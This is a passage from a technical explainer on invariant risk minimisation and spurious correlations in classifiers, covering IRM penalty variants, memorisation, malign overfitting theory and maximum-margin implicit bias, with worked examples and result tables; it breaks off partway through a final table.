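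The weight on the background is harmless as long as new pictures contain only combinations of values that occur in training. If the background signal were twice as strong in a new environment, a cow on sand would score 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the classifier would label it a camel. Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. ERM and IRM both succeed if the training data cover every combination of feature values, but can fail if the spurious features take new values. If the invariant features can take new values too, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere.

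This matters for the cow classifier because people usually label a picture by looking at the animal, so the background adds no information about the label. Colored MNIST is different, because the colour partly reveals which labels were flipped. Ahuja and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which IRM did much better than ERM on the original dataset, but no better on a version where the digit contained all the available information about the label. Success on Colored MNIST may therefore be weak evidence of success on ordinary labelled photographs. The difficulty is specific to classification. The 2019 guarantee for linear regression holds even when the invariant features contain all the information about the label.

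Their remedy is an *information bottleneck*, which favours predictors that retain as little information about the input as possible. Among predictors that meet the IRM condition and have low enough error, it selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much the output varies. In the cow example, suppose the background agrees with the animal 90% of the time. Keeping both features takes about 1.47 bits, while keeping either one alone takes 1 bit. The bottleneck selects the animal because it is the only single feature that gives zero error.

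The guarantee for classification has several conditions:

- The classifier is linear, and a gap separates the two classes in the invariant features.
- The invariant features are bounded and take no new values after training.
- The spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded, continuous noise.
- The permitted error equals the true rate of label noise.

Under these conditions the bottleneck works even without the invariance constraint, but in other cases it can select the shortcut. Suppose the label depends on whether two invariant bits differ, with 25% label noise, and a spurious bit copies the label with 10% errors in one environment and 20% in the other. The spurious bit has half the combined entropy of the two invariant bits and predicts the label better, so the bottleneck alone selects it. The invariance constraint rules it out because its error rate varies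 between environments, which is why Ahuja and colleagues use the constraint and the bottleneck together.

Low entropy does not certify that a model ignores spurious correlations either. If the background matched the animal in every training picture, a model that used both features would need no more bits than one that used only the animal, so the bottleneck could not distinguish the two models.

### Watching the penalty disappear

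Lin and colleagues observed the effect of memorisation on Colored MNIST. They trained networks with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 images and tracked the V-REx penalty without using it in training. To measure reliance on colour, they switched the colour of every test image between red and green and calculated the percentage of predictions that changed. A network that ignored colour would score 0%, and one that used only colour would score 100%.

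Both measures started low and rose as the network learned to use colour. The share of changed predictions then fell somewhat as the network learned the digits, and levelled off at 60–70%. The penalty fell to zero as the network began to memorise the labels, sooner in wider networks and with fewer images. When Lin and colleagues tracked the IRMv1 penalty instead, with 5,000 or 10,000 images, it also fell to zero, while 70–80% of predictions still changed with the colour.

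Training with the penalties reduced the models' use of colour, but a penalty of zero was still not a reliable sign that they ignored it. Lin and colleagues tried IRMv1, V-REx and InvRat, a variant that estimates the penalty by searching for a better classifier in each environment. All three penalties fell to about zero, yet 20–40% of predictions still changed with the colour.

They also reduced the number of training images while keeping the network the same. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, where the colours are reversed. The reference model was trained on images without the spurious colour.

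| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.80% | 13.58% | 18.20% | 21.04% |
| IRMv1 | 67.45% | 58.67% | 35.60% | 26.19% |
| V-REx | 69.12% | 63.35% | 43.17% | 32.55% |
| Bayesian IRM | 69.97% | 67.02% | 66.40% | 60.01% |
| Reference model | 72.45% | 69.45% | 66.99% | 64.15% |

IRMv1 lost 41 points when the number of images fell from 50,000 to 5,000, while the reference model lost 8, so the difficulty of learning digits from fewer images explains only a small part of IRMv1's decline. The settings may have contributed, since Lin and colleagues took them from earlier work that used 50,000 images.

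Network size also matters. With 10,000 images, V-REx's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the hidden layers grew from 64 units to 1,024. But a large network does not always fail. With 50,000 images, Yoshida and Slavakis found that IRMv1 scored 65.7% on a small network with about 0.3 million parameters and 64.7% on ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million. They chose their models using data from the test environment, which may have excluded those that had memorised most.

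Standard methods of limiting memorisation helped only partly. Lin and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted the data fully. These are the results for 10,000 images:

| Method | Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0 | no | 95.21% | 21.84% |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | no | 86.39% | 35.60% |
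| IRMv1 | 0.01 | no | 65.29% | 49.78% |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | no | 50.47% | 50.44% |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | yes | 84.20% | 41.92% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | yes | 63.61% | 50.69% |
| Bayesian IRM | 0.001 | no | 66.67% | 66.40% |

With the strongest weight decay, the network did no better than chance. Its accuracy was the same in training and testing, so it was invariant but useless, like the predictor that always outputs 0.

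### Invariant predictors that fail an exact test

Memorisation cannot fully explain failures on small datasets. Lin and colleagues also fitted linear models with only four inputs, two of them invariant. IRMv1's test error rose from 2.15 with 5,000 training examples to 13.75 with 500, while the reference model's error stayed at about 1. A linear model with four inputs cannot memorise 500 noisy examples, so a more likely cause is sampling noise, which makes the penalty inaccurate.

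Sampling noise can also make a truly invariant predictor fail the test, as the slightly shifted error rates under premise 1 showed. Kamath and colleagues consider it extremely likely that no useful predictor will meet the exact condition on finite samples from every environment. At a moderate weight, the IRMv1 penalty allows small deviations from that condition. In the premise 1 example, as the weight increased, the penalty's solutions for the shifted rates stayed close to those for the exact rates, then jumped to the predictor that always outputs 0.

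Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing the weight gradually as the amount of data grows. Another option is to accept any classifier whose loss is within ε of the best possible loss in each environment, but they call a practical version of this an open challenge.

Allowing some tolerance would make the test usable for simple predictors. On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with the logistic loss, the digit rule outputs ±1.10, and sampling noise gives it an average squared derivative of about 0.23/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples per environment. With 10,000 examples per environment, that average is about 0.00002, and a tolerance a few times larger would nearly always accept the digit rule.

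But the same tolerance would accept the memorising network with a margin of 10 on every example, whose squared derivative is about a hundred times smaller. The digit rule would need about 1.1 million examples per environment to reach that value. Any upper limit on the penalty that accepts the digit rule therefore also accepts the memorising network. When the labels are noisy, a penalty far below the level expected by chance is a sign of memorisation rather than invariance.

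### Bayesian IRM

Lin and colleagues' own fix, Bayesian IRM, replaces the single classifier on top of the representation with a probability distribution over classifiers. It estimates one distribution from each environment's data and another from the pooled data. The penalty is how much better, on average, each environment's distribution predicts that environment's labels than the pooled distribution does.

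In the simplest version, the classifier multiplies the network's output by a single scale, as in IRMv1, but the scale is drawn at random around 1. If the spread is wide enough, some draws are negative and turn correct answers into wrong ones, and the loss on those answers grows with the margin. The network then cannot bring its loss and penalty to zero just by making its outputs larger.

This improved accuracy. With 5,000 images, Bayesian IRM reached 60.01%, compared with 26.19% for IRMv1 and 64.15% for the reference model. With 10,000 images, widening the network from 64 to 1,024 units lowered Bayesian IRM's accuracy only from 67.4% to 63.5%. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on 20,000 images, the full method scored 67.02%, while a version with single classifiers instead of distributions scored 57.26%.

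There is also some evidence that the Bayesian penalty became more informative. As it fell during training, the share of predictions that changed with the colour also fell towards zero. But these networks had all trained on that penalty. A more direct check would be to compute it for the ERM networks whose V-REx penalty had vanished and see whether it stayed high.

The theory does not provide a certificate either. Lin and colleagues prove that if the representation contains no spurious features, the penalty approaches zero as the data grow. A certificate needs the converse, that if the penalty approaches zero, the representation contains no spurious features. On CifarMnist, where each image combines a photograph with a digit that acts as the shortcut, Bayesian IRM scored 59.3%, better than the 52.3% of the best earlier method but far below the reference model's 83.7%.

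### Sparse IRM

Another way to prevent memorisation is to limit how many features the model may use. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear model with invariant, spurious and random noise features. If there are more features than training examples, a model that uses every feature can fit the labels perfectly and pass the invariance test. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, a model can fit the labels perfectly and pass without using any invariant feature.

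They therefore limit the number of features to *K*. They prove that if *K* equals the true number of invariant features and each environment has enough examples, the invariant features have a lower IRM objective than any other set of at most *K* features. The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. If the permitted chance of failure is 5%, going from a thousand features to a million would increase that logarithmic term by about 70%.

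In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025), Du and Banerjee report two errors in the proof: it did not distinguish losses measured on a sample from losses on the true distribution, and it left out a term that arises when a set of features cannot describe the label correctly. Their corrected theorem keeps the logarithmic dependence on the total number of features, but the requirement also grows polynomially with the number of invariant features. The theorem assumes that the noise in the spurious features differs between environments, which is a form of premise 3.

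Du and Banerjee also point out that the original method does not do what its theorem describes. It removes weights throughout the network, but the last layer can still use every feature. After each training step, their own method keeps a fixed number of the largest last-layer weights and sets the others to zero. With ResNet-18 on a dataset that combines photographs and digits, test accuracy was 52.9% for IRMv1, 57.3% for the original sparse method and 62.4% for theirs. The reference model, which was given only the photographs, scored 77.9%.

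Limiting the number of features the last layer can use could, in principle, make the measured penalty meaningful again. If the features come from a network trained on other data, and the classifier is limited to far fewer of them than there are training examples, it cannot memorise the labels. But if the rest of the network trains on the same labels, a single feature could contain the memorised labels, and limiting the last layer would not prevent this.

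The experiments were also far from meeting the theorem's conditions. With ResNet-18, the sparse methods removed only 12% of the weights. On a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, the original sparse method reached 92.2% training accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the reference model, so it must still have been using colour or memorising labels, even though its test accuracy of 65.2% was better than IRMv1's 58.9%.

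### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis change the IRMv1 penalty by squaring each example's derivative before averaging, so derivatives of opposite sign no longer cancel. One variant adds the variance of this average across environments. The other gives extra weight to the environment where the average is largest and can give the rest negative weights, which imitates an environment more extreme than any in training.

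This makes no difference for a network that has memorised the labels, because each example's loss and derivative are zero, and so are the average and variance of the derivatives. With the squared loss, the new quantity is zero only if every output is 0 or exactly equals the label. On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the digit rule has a value of 0.19 in both environments, while the colour rule has values of 0.18 and 0.32. The variance could therefore expose the colour rule, but a network that had memorised the noisy labels would score better than the digit rule.

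The method does improve accuracy a little. With ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, adding the variance term raised the accuracy of IRMv1 from 64.7% to 68.1% and that of Bayesian IRM from 66.5% to 69.0%, although these experiments used data from the test environment to choose the model. On PACS, a set of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, IRMv1 with the variance term scored 75.9%, below plain ERM's 76.7%.

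Yoshida and Slavakis also compared the ordinary IRMv1 penalty with test accuracy over the last 50 rounds of training on Colored MNIST. Plain IRMv1 brought the penalty closest to zero but had lower test accuracy than both of their variants, so anyone choosing among the three methods by the smallest training penalty would have picked the least accurate one.

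## Why classifiers that separate their training data can fail to be invariant

A model that fits its training data perfectly passes the invariance test whether or not it is invariant. Wald and colleagues prove that in some settings no method can find an invariant model among those that fit perfectly. In the problems they construct, a learning rule can find a classifier that hardly uses the spurious feature. But any learning rule whose classifier puts every training example on the correct side of its boundary, by a large enough margin, relies on that feature so heavily that it does no better than guessing in some environment.

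They call this "malign overfitting". The contrast is with *benign overfitting*, the usual name for the fact that models which fit even the noise in their training data often predict well on new data from the same source. (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) prefers "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already suggests bad generalisation.)

### The model

The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input *x* is a list of *d* numbers:

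*x* = *y*·*c* + *y*·θₑ·*s* + σ·noise

The vector *c* is the core direction, whose relation to the label never changes. The vector *s* is the spurious direction, at right angles to *c*. Its strength θₑ depends on the environment and can be anything from −1 to 1. The noise is Gaussian and independent in each of the *d* coordinates.

The training data come from two environments with *N₁* and *N₂* examples, *N* in total. The shortcut has full strength in the first environment (θ₁ = 1) and is weaker in the second. The learner is given the environment of each example, but not the directions *c* and *s*.

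A linear classifier predicts the sign of *w*·*x*. In an environment with strength θ, its error is

*Q*( (*w*·*c* + θ·*w*·*s*) / (σ|*w*|) )

where *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. If *w*·*s* is zero, the error is the same in every environment. If *w*·*s* is positive and at least as large as *w*·*c*, the error at θ = −1 is at least one half. The robust error here is the largest error over all θ from −1 to 1, so proving that a classifier fails only requires showing that *w*·*s* is at least *w*·*c*.

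The theorem also uses the *normalised margin*, which is the smallest value of *y*(*w*·*x*) over the training examples, divided by |*w*|σ√*d*. The factor σ√*d* is roughly the length of a typical input.

### The three parts of the theorem

Choose the two sample sizes, a target error and a normalised margin γ of at most 1/(4√*N*). Wald and colleagues prove that, for suitable θ₂ and sample sizes that are not very small, there are values of *d*, σ and the lengths of *c* and *s* for which all of the following hold:

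1. **Invariance is attainable.** A two-phase algorithm, described below, learns a classifier whose robust error is below the target, with probability at least 99%.
2. **Interpolation is attainable.** The average of *y*·*x* over all the training examples, used as *w*, separates the training data with a normalised margin above γ, again with probability at least 99%.
3. **Interpolation precludes invariance.** If *c* and *s* point in random directions, any classifier that a learning rule computes from the data, and that separates them with a normalised margin of at least γ, has a robust error of at least one half, with probability at least 99%.

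The third part applies to every penalty and optimiser, and even to methods that use the environment labels. In these settings, a perfect training score with a sizeable margin is therefore evidence *against* invariance.

The spurious correlation must not reverse too strongly in the smaller environment. The exact condition is θ₂ > −*N₁*γ/√(288*N₂*). With *N₁* = 800, *N₂* = 100 and the largest permitted margin, θ₂ must be above about −0.04.

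### An invariant classifier that nobody can find

The title of the paper's conference version calls interpolation and invariance "Fundamentally at Odds", which is broader than the theorem. A classifier that is both interpolating and invariant does exist in this model, but it is difficult to find.

Suppose the environments have 800 and 100 examples, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, so the shortcut is absent from the smaller one. Let σ be 1 and *d* be 9 million, and let the squared lengths of *c* and *s* be 500 and 2,000. These numbers are illustrative and are not the constants in the proof. The table compares three classifiers in this example.

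| Classifier | Training examples wrong | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all the examples | 0 of 900 | under 0.001% | over 99.999% |
| Average of the smaller environment only | about 39 of 900 | 5% | 5% |
| Average of all the examples, with *s* removed | 0 of 900 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The last classifier is the best on every count, but building it requires knowing *s*.

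Subtracting one environment's average from the other's gives a poor estimate of *s*. Because *c* appears equally in both averages, it cancels, leaving *s* plus noise. The noise has a length of about 318, compared with about 45 for *s*, so the estimate points mostly in the wrong direction. Removing the estimated direction from the average of all the examples lowers *w*·*s* by only about 2%.

The third part of the theorem shows that no other way of using the same data would do well enough at the required margin. So the existence of a good interpolating model is no reason to think training has produced it.

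### Why a positive margin brings in the shortcut

Let *zᵢ* be a training input multiplied by its label, so that the classifier gets example *i* right when *w*·*zᵢ* is positive. Any *w* is a weighted sum of the *zᵢ* plus a part at right angles to all of them:

*w* = Σ βᵢ*zᵢ* + *w*⊥

The part *w*⊥ does little to strengthen the core feature or cancel the shortcut. The learner gets information about *c* and *s* only from the data, so outside the space that the data span, the two directions are effectively random. A vector chosen without knowledge of a random direction overlaps with it by only about 1/√*d* of its length, which is 1/3,000 in the example.

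That leaves the coefficients βᵢ. In high dimensions, the noise in one example is almost at right angles to the noise in any other, while each noise vector has a squared length of about σ²*d*. When that term is large enough, an example's score comes mainly from its own coefficient:

*w*·*zᵢ* ≈ βᵢσ²*d*

So a large enough margin on every example requires every coefficient to be positive. Now let *B₁* and *B₂* be the sums of the coefficients in the two environments. Each *zᵢ* contains one copy of *c* and θₑ copies of *s*, which gives

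*w*·*c* ≈ |*c*|²(*B₁* + *B₂*)

*w*·*s* ≈ |*s*|²(*B₁* + θ₂*B₂*)

If θ₂ is zero or positive, nothing can cancel *B₁*, because all the coefficients are positive. The classifier has to rely on the shortcut to some extent.

The classifier could still dilute the shortcut by putting far more weight on the smaller environment, so the theorem requires a minimum margin. Scale *w* so that the squares of the coefficients sum to 1. A normalised margin of γ then makes each coefficient at least about γ, so *B₁* is at least about *N₁*γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, *B₂* is at most √*N₂*. If *s* is long enough compared with *c*, these bounds force *w*·*s* above *w*·*c*, and the robust error is at least one half. The bounds also explain the condition on θ₂, which keeps the smaller environment from cancelling the larger one's contribution when θ₂ is negative.

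*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a closely related mechanism. In its setup, each example also has dimensions of its own. A model can reach zero training loss without learning the core feature by following the spurious feature for the majority examples and using those private dimensions to memorise the minority. In the setup of Wald and colleagues, the noise provides the private dimensions.

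### Learning in two phases

The algorithm in the first part of the theorem avoids the problem by not requiring a perfect fit:

1. Split the data from each environment in half.
2. On one half, fit a separate classifier for each environment, *w₁* and *w₂*.
3. On the other half, choose two numbers *v₁* and *v₂* so that the combination *v₁w₁* + *v₂w₂* predicts well while meeting an invariance constraint.

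The constraint could be that true +1 cases have the same average score in both environments. In the linear model, those averages differ by (θ₁ − θ₂)·*w*·*s*, so if θ₁ ≠ θ₂, they are equal only when *w*·*s* is zero.

This comparison would be misleading on the data used to compute *w₁* and *w₂*, because each example's own noise contributes heavily to its score. Scores on the second half of the data have no such contribution. Step 3 also has little room to overfit, however many dimensions the inputs have, because it learns only two numbers.

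Suppose *w₁* and *w₂* are simple averages. Both contain *c* at full strength, but *w₁* contains *s* with coefficient 1 and *w₂* contains it with coefficient θ₂. In the example above, θ₂ is 0, so the right combination is *w₂* alone. That half of the data has only 50 examples, so the error of *w₂* is about 12% in every environment. The theorem can guarantee a much lower error because the dimension and signal strengths are chosen to make that possible.

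If θ₂ were 0.5, the right combination would be *w₂* − 0.5*w₁*, which cancels *s* and leaves half of *c*. The examples from the larger environment would then have negative coefficients. With the other numbers unchanged, this classifier would get all 400 of the examples behind *w₁* wrong, so anyone judging it by training accuracy would reject it. Yet it would be right on about 72% of new examples in every environment, including the one those 400 came from.

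Last-layer retraining is similar in structure to the two-phase method. However, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on data with balanced groups, whereas the two-phase method uses held-out data from the original environments and relies on the constraint.

### The experiments

Wald and colleagues first checked the argument in simulations of their model, with 800 and 100 training examples and 15 random seeds. They compared ERM with five methods: IRMv1, V-REx, GroupDRO, CORAL and MMD, which matches the whole distribution of features across environments. In low dimensions, the five methods were more robust than ERM. As the dimension grew and these methods began to fit all the training data, their results approached those of ERM. The two-phase method stayed robust without fitting all the training data.

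The proof assumes a spurious signal much larger than the core one, but the failure also occurred in these simulations, where *s* was only twice as long as *c*.

The other experiment used Waterbirds and linear classifiers with a varying number of random features, aiming to equalise the rate of missed positive cases across environments. A standard fairness penalty did this when there were few features, but stopped working from about 1,000 features, roughly where the models began to fit every training label. The two-phase method reduced the gap between environments by about 20% for every number of features.

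The benefit on real images was steady but well short of invariance. Because the features were random and only the linear part was trained, the experiment stayed close to the theory, but it doesn't show what happens when a network learns its own features.

### Small margins and reversed environments

The theorem shows that for each margin, there is a problem on which every rule with that margin fails. On any particular problem, a rule with a smaller margin may succeed.

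The worked example shows how. For a robust error below one half, each coefficient in the smaller environment has to be more than 24 times as large as each one in the larger environment. At a normalised margin of 1/120, the largest that the theorem allows for 900 examples, the ratio can reach only about 15. But a classifier with a ratio of 100 would still separate all 900 examples, and its error at θ = −1 would be only about 10%. Its normalised margin is about 0.0007, less than a tenth of 1/120. Whether training would ever stop at such a classifier is another matter, since IRMv1 itself tends to favour large margins. (See "How training chooses among the models that pass".)

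Interpolation is much less harmful when the smaller group has the reversed correlation. In *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) studied nearly the same Gaussian model, with a majority group at θ = 1 and a minority group at θ = −1. They used the VS-loss, a version of the logistic loss that multiplies the output by a smaller factor for minority examples. The classifier then needs a larger output on those examples to reach the same loss, so it has larger margins on them.

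The formula for *w*·*s* shows why this helps. If there are 800 majority and 100 minority examples, and each minority example has 8 times the coefficient of a majority one, then *B₁* and *B₂* are equal. With θ₂ = −1, the spurious contributions then cancel while the core contributions add up. Every coefficient is positive, so the classifier can separate the training data without relying on the shortcut.

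Behnia and colleagues prove that the worst-group error of such a classifier is at most

*Q*(constant × *R* / √*d*)

where *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of *c* and *s*. The error vanishes if *R* grows faster than √*d*, whatever the imbalance between the groups. They extend the result to noisy training labels, which an interpolating classifier fits along with the rest. Their proof requires the core signal to be at least as strong as the spurious one, and the dimension to be large compared with the square of the number of examples.

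The two theorems do not conflict. When the second environment is fully reversed, Wald and colleagues' theorem applies only if the first environment is more than about 4,608 times as large. At that imbalance, the coefficients that cancel the shortcut would reduce the normalised margin far below the required minimum.

Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, analyzed how the larger minority margins affect both groups' error. They prove upper and lower bounds on each group's error that match up to constants. The error falls exponentially with a quantity that depends on the group's size and weighting. One of their simulations has 190 majority and 10 minority examples in 100,000 dimensions, with equally strong core and spurious signals. If both groups have the same target margin, the exponent is about 113 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority, before multiplying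 by an unknown constant. If the target margins are inversely proportional to group size, it is about 5.9 for both. This makes the classifier much more accurate on the minority but somewhat less accurate on the majority. Adding an ordinary penalty on large weights improved the minority's results somewhat but did not remove the trade-off.

So not every interpolating classifier fails, even among linear models. But the remedy requires every training example to be labeled for the spurious attribute. Someone who has those labels already knows what the shortcut is and has little need for a test to find out whether one exists. The remedy also doesn't help when the shortcut correlates with the label in the same direction at two hospitals, which is the case Wald and colleagues' theorem covers.

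### Random directions and prior knowledge

The third part of the theorem assumes that *c* and *s* point in random directions. The directions of real features are not random, and a learner with the right prior knowledge might search the right ones.

For many standard methods, though, assuming that the directions are random loses little generality. *The downside of rotation invariance in neural net training* (2024) points out that a network with a fully connected input layer, trained by gradient descent from a rotation-invariant starting distribution, treats all directions alike. Rotating the inputs makes the weights rotate to compensate, and the predictions stay the same. Rotation also leaves the distribution of Gaussian noise unchanged, so such a learner does equally well for every pair of directions with the same lengths. If it fails on random directions, it therefore fails on any particular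 pair. The same is true of a linear classifier trained from zero by plain gradient descent, with or without a penalty that depends only on its outputs.

Methods that favour rules with few inputs can avoid this failure. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) assumes that the true rule depends on at most *k* of the input features and that the learner considers only rules of that kind. With enough training examples, every such rule that fits them will probably also work on any new distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by that rule and the true rule, even if all the other features change arbitrarily.

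This positive result holds for all interpolating rules at once. It would protect a cow classifier from changes in the thousands of background details that the classifier never uses. But if the classifier uses grass, the guarantee requires the new distribution to match the old one on grass too, so it doesn't cover a cow on a beach.

### Other shifts and non-linear networks

The kind of change between environments also matters. In Wald and colleagues' model, the relation between the spurious direction and the label changes. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, prove that overfitting can remain benign under covariate shift if the variation in the new inputs meets certain structural conditions, but it may not otherwise. *On the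 Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) finds that, in models built on random features, an estimator with near-optimal error on the original distribution can have an excess error that does not converge to zero on the new one when the inputs shift significantly.

Wald and colleagues' proof does not carry over to networks that learn their own features, because it depends on writing the classifier as a weighted sum of the training inputs. The closest result for a non-linear network covers one training procedure, not every interpolating rule. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a network with one layer of ReLU units and a linear output layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent. Its inputs are *d* bits, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ,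 a rule known as XOR. A third bit agrees with the label except in a small share λ of cases, which form the minority group.

The third bit is the simpler signal, because it predicts the label by itself while each of the first two bits is useless without the other. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns the third bit first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority correctly by a wide margin, those examples change the weights very little, and the XOR rule stays suppressed. If λ shrinks fast enough as the dimension grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority. This happens even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

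This result shows that a non-linear network can come to prefer a shortcut without memorisation. It does not prove malign overfitting, because each training step uses fresh examples, which leaves no fixed training set to memorise, and the setup has no environments or invariance penalty. The outcome seems milder when the minority is a fixed share of the data. LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network then eventually learns XOR but keeps the spurious feature in a separate set of units.

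*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) studies memorisation, the other half of the mechanism, in deep overparameterised networks. It uses "spurious memorization" to mean a network's ability to classify minority training examples correctly by memorising them in a certain part of the model. This resembles how the linear classifier uses the noise in each example, but the parallel is empirical and gives no lower bound on the error.

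The theorem also does not apply to invariances that designers build in. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in a picture, and training on randomly recoloured copies makes colour a poor guide to the label. In the linear model, such measures correspond to the last row of the table, where someone removes *s* and the remaining inputs can be fitted perfectly without harm. To use these measures, someone must already have identified the change that should make no difference.

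## How training chooses among the models that pass

The impossibility theorem of Wald and colleagues covers problems where every large-margin classifier learnable from the data fails. In many other problems, some models that fit the training data perfectly rely on the shortcut and others hardly use it, and both kinds have an invariance penalty near zero. Which kind training produces depends on its implicit bias.

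For linear classifiers, theory describes this bias exactly. With the logistic loss and training data that a linear classifier can separate, larger weights always lower the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing them without limit. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the *direction* of the weights nevertheless converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. For a given length of the weight vector, this is the classifier with the largest margin on its worst training example. Equivalently, it is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

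minimise |*w*|² subject to *y*(*w*·*x*) ≥ 1 for every training example

Training therefore favours whichever features can fit the data with the smallest weights.

### Why a shortcut can need smaller weights

Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures of cows and camels, and each picture contains three things:

- a background signal of +1 or −1, which matches the label in 950 pictures
- an animal signal of +1 or −1, which is harder to read and matches the label in 800 pictures, independently of the background
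- a pattern of random specks, with a squared length of 100, at right angles to the specks in every other picture.

The specks make memorisation possible because a weight on one picture's specks changes only that picture's score. Raising the score by *t* this way adds *t*²/100 to the squared length of the weights.

A classifier with a weight of 1 on the background gets 950 pictures right with a margin of 1. The other 50 score −1, so it has to raise each of those scores by 2 to reach the same margin. The squared length of its weight vector is then 1 + 50 × 4/100 = 3. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the animal has 200 exceptions to memorise, so its squared length is 1 + 200 × 4/100 = 9.

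Adjusting the weights to make each solution as short as possible gives these results. The last column gives the results in a new environment where the background matches the label only 5% of the time.

| Classifier | Weight on background | Weight on animal | Squared length | Error, same source | Error, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.82 | 0 | 2.64 | 5% | 95% |
| Animal only | 0 | 0.55 | 6.73 | 20% | 20% |
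| Maximum margin | 0.73 | 0.19 | 2.34 | 5% | 95% |

The maximum-margin classifier uses both signals, but it follows the background whenever they disagree.

All three classifiers give every training picture a margin of exactly 1. Multiplying all their weights by 10 raises every margin to 10, and the three still have identical losses and identical IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, however the pictures are divided into environments. Nothing computed from the outputs on the training pictures could distinguish the classifier that ignores the background from the two that follow it.

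Ordinary validation would make the choice worse by favoring the two classifiers that follow the background, because they are more accurate on new pictures from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, which implies that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on the training distribution.

### Larger models and rarer exceptions

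The example simplifies an argument from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which studies a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. To fit the training data, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature must memorise the minority examples, where the shortcut fails, so the squared length of its weight vector grows with the number of those examples. For a classifier that uses only the core feature, the squared length grows with the total number of examples, because the core feature is noisy and leaves a constant share of them to memorise.

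The theorem requires extreme conditions. The minority makes up at most one example in 2,001, the shortcut is nearly noiseless, and the noise features are so weak that memorising examples takes large weights. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise features, and with unlimited data, training that gives each group equal weight can keep that error below one quarter.

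The effect also appeared under milder conditions. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues varied the width of a network while giving each group equal weight in the loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wide networks that fitted the training data perfectly had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features. Models with enough features to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

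Equal weighting did not help the large models because the maximum-margin problem contains one constraint per example. Multiplying an example's loss by 20 changes how quickly gradient descent approaches the solution, but not the solution itself.

Removing majority examples does change the maximum-margin classifier. In the cow example, if only 50 of the 950 majority pictures are kept, to match the 50 exceptions, the classifier has a weight of 0 on the background and 0.3 on the animal. Sagawa and colleagues did the same with CelebA, and a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. Like the reweighting methods, this requires labels for the shortcut.

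### When the core feature is always right

A noisy core feature makes the background useful for classification, but the maximum-margin classifier can follow the background even when the animal signal is never wrong. Suppose the animal signal matches the label in all 1,000 pictures but is half as strong as the background signal. On new pictures, the maximum-margin classifier gets 0.40 from the animal and 0.49 from the background, so it misclassifies every cow on sand. Its squared length is 1.59, while the shortest classifier that ignores the background has a squared length of 2.86.

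This failure depends on the specks. Without them, the classifier would have to use the same two weights to give a margin of 1 to both cows on grass and cows on sand. Any weight on the background would reduce one of those margins, so the best background weight would be zero. With the specks, the classifier can use smaller weights overall by relying partly on the background for most pictures and memorising specks to supply part of the margin missing in the other 50.

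Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this kind of imbalance *geometric skew*. They looked for failures in tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core features determine the label and have the same distribution everywhere, while the shortcut takes only two values in training and is independent of the core features given the label. One task used MNIST digits with an extra number representing the background colour. The more strongly this number correlated with the label in training, the less accurate the maximum-margin classifier was on test data where the correlation was reversed.

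They also identify a *statistical skew*, which affects classifiers that have trained for only a finite time. It can occur even if the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Take the version with no specks, let both signals have strength 1, and let the background match the label in a share *p* of the pictures. With the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the margin, continuous gradient descent from zero has an exact solution. If *a* is the weight on the animal and *b* the weight on the background, then at time *t*

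*a* + *b* = log(1 + 2*pt*) and *a* − *b* = log(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*)

The left-hand sides are the margins of the majority and the minority. With *p* = 0.95, the weights are:

| Training time *t* | Weight on animal | Weight on background | Ratio of background to animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
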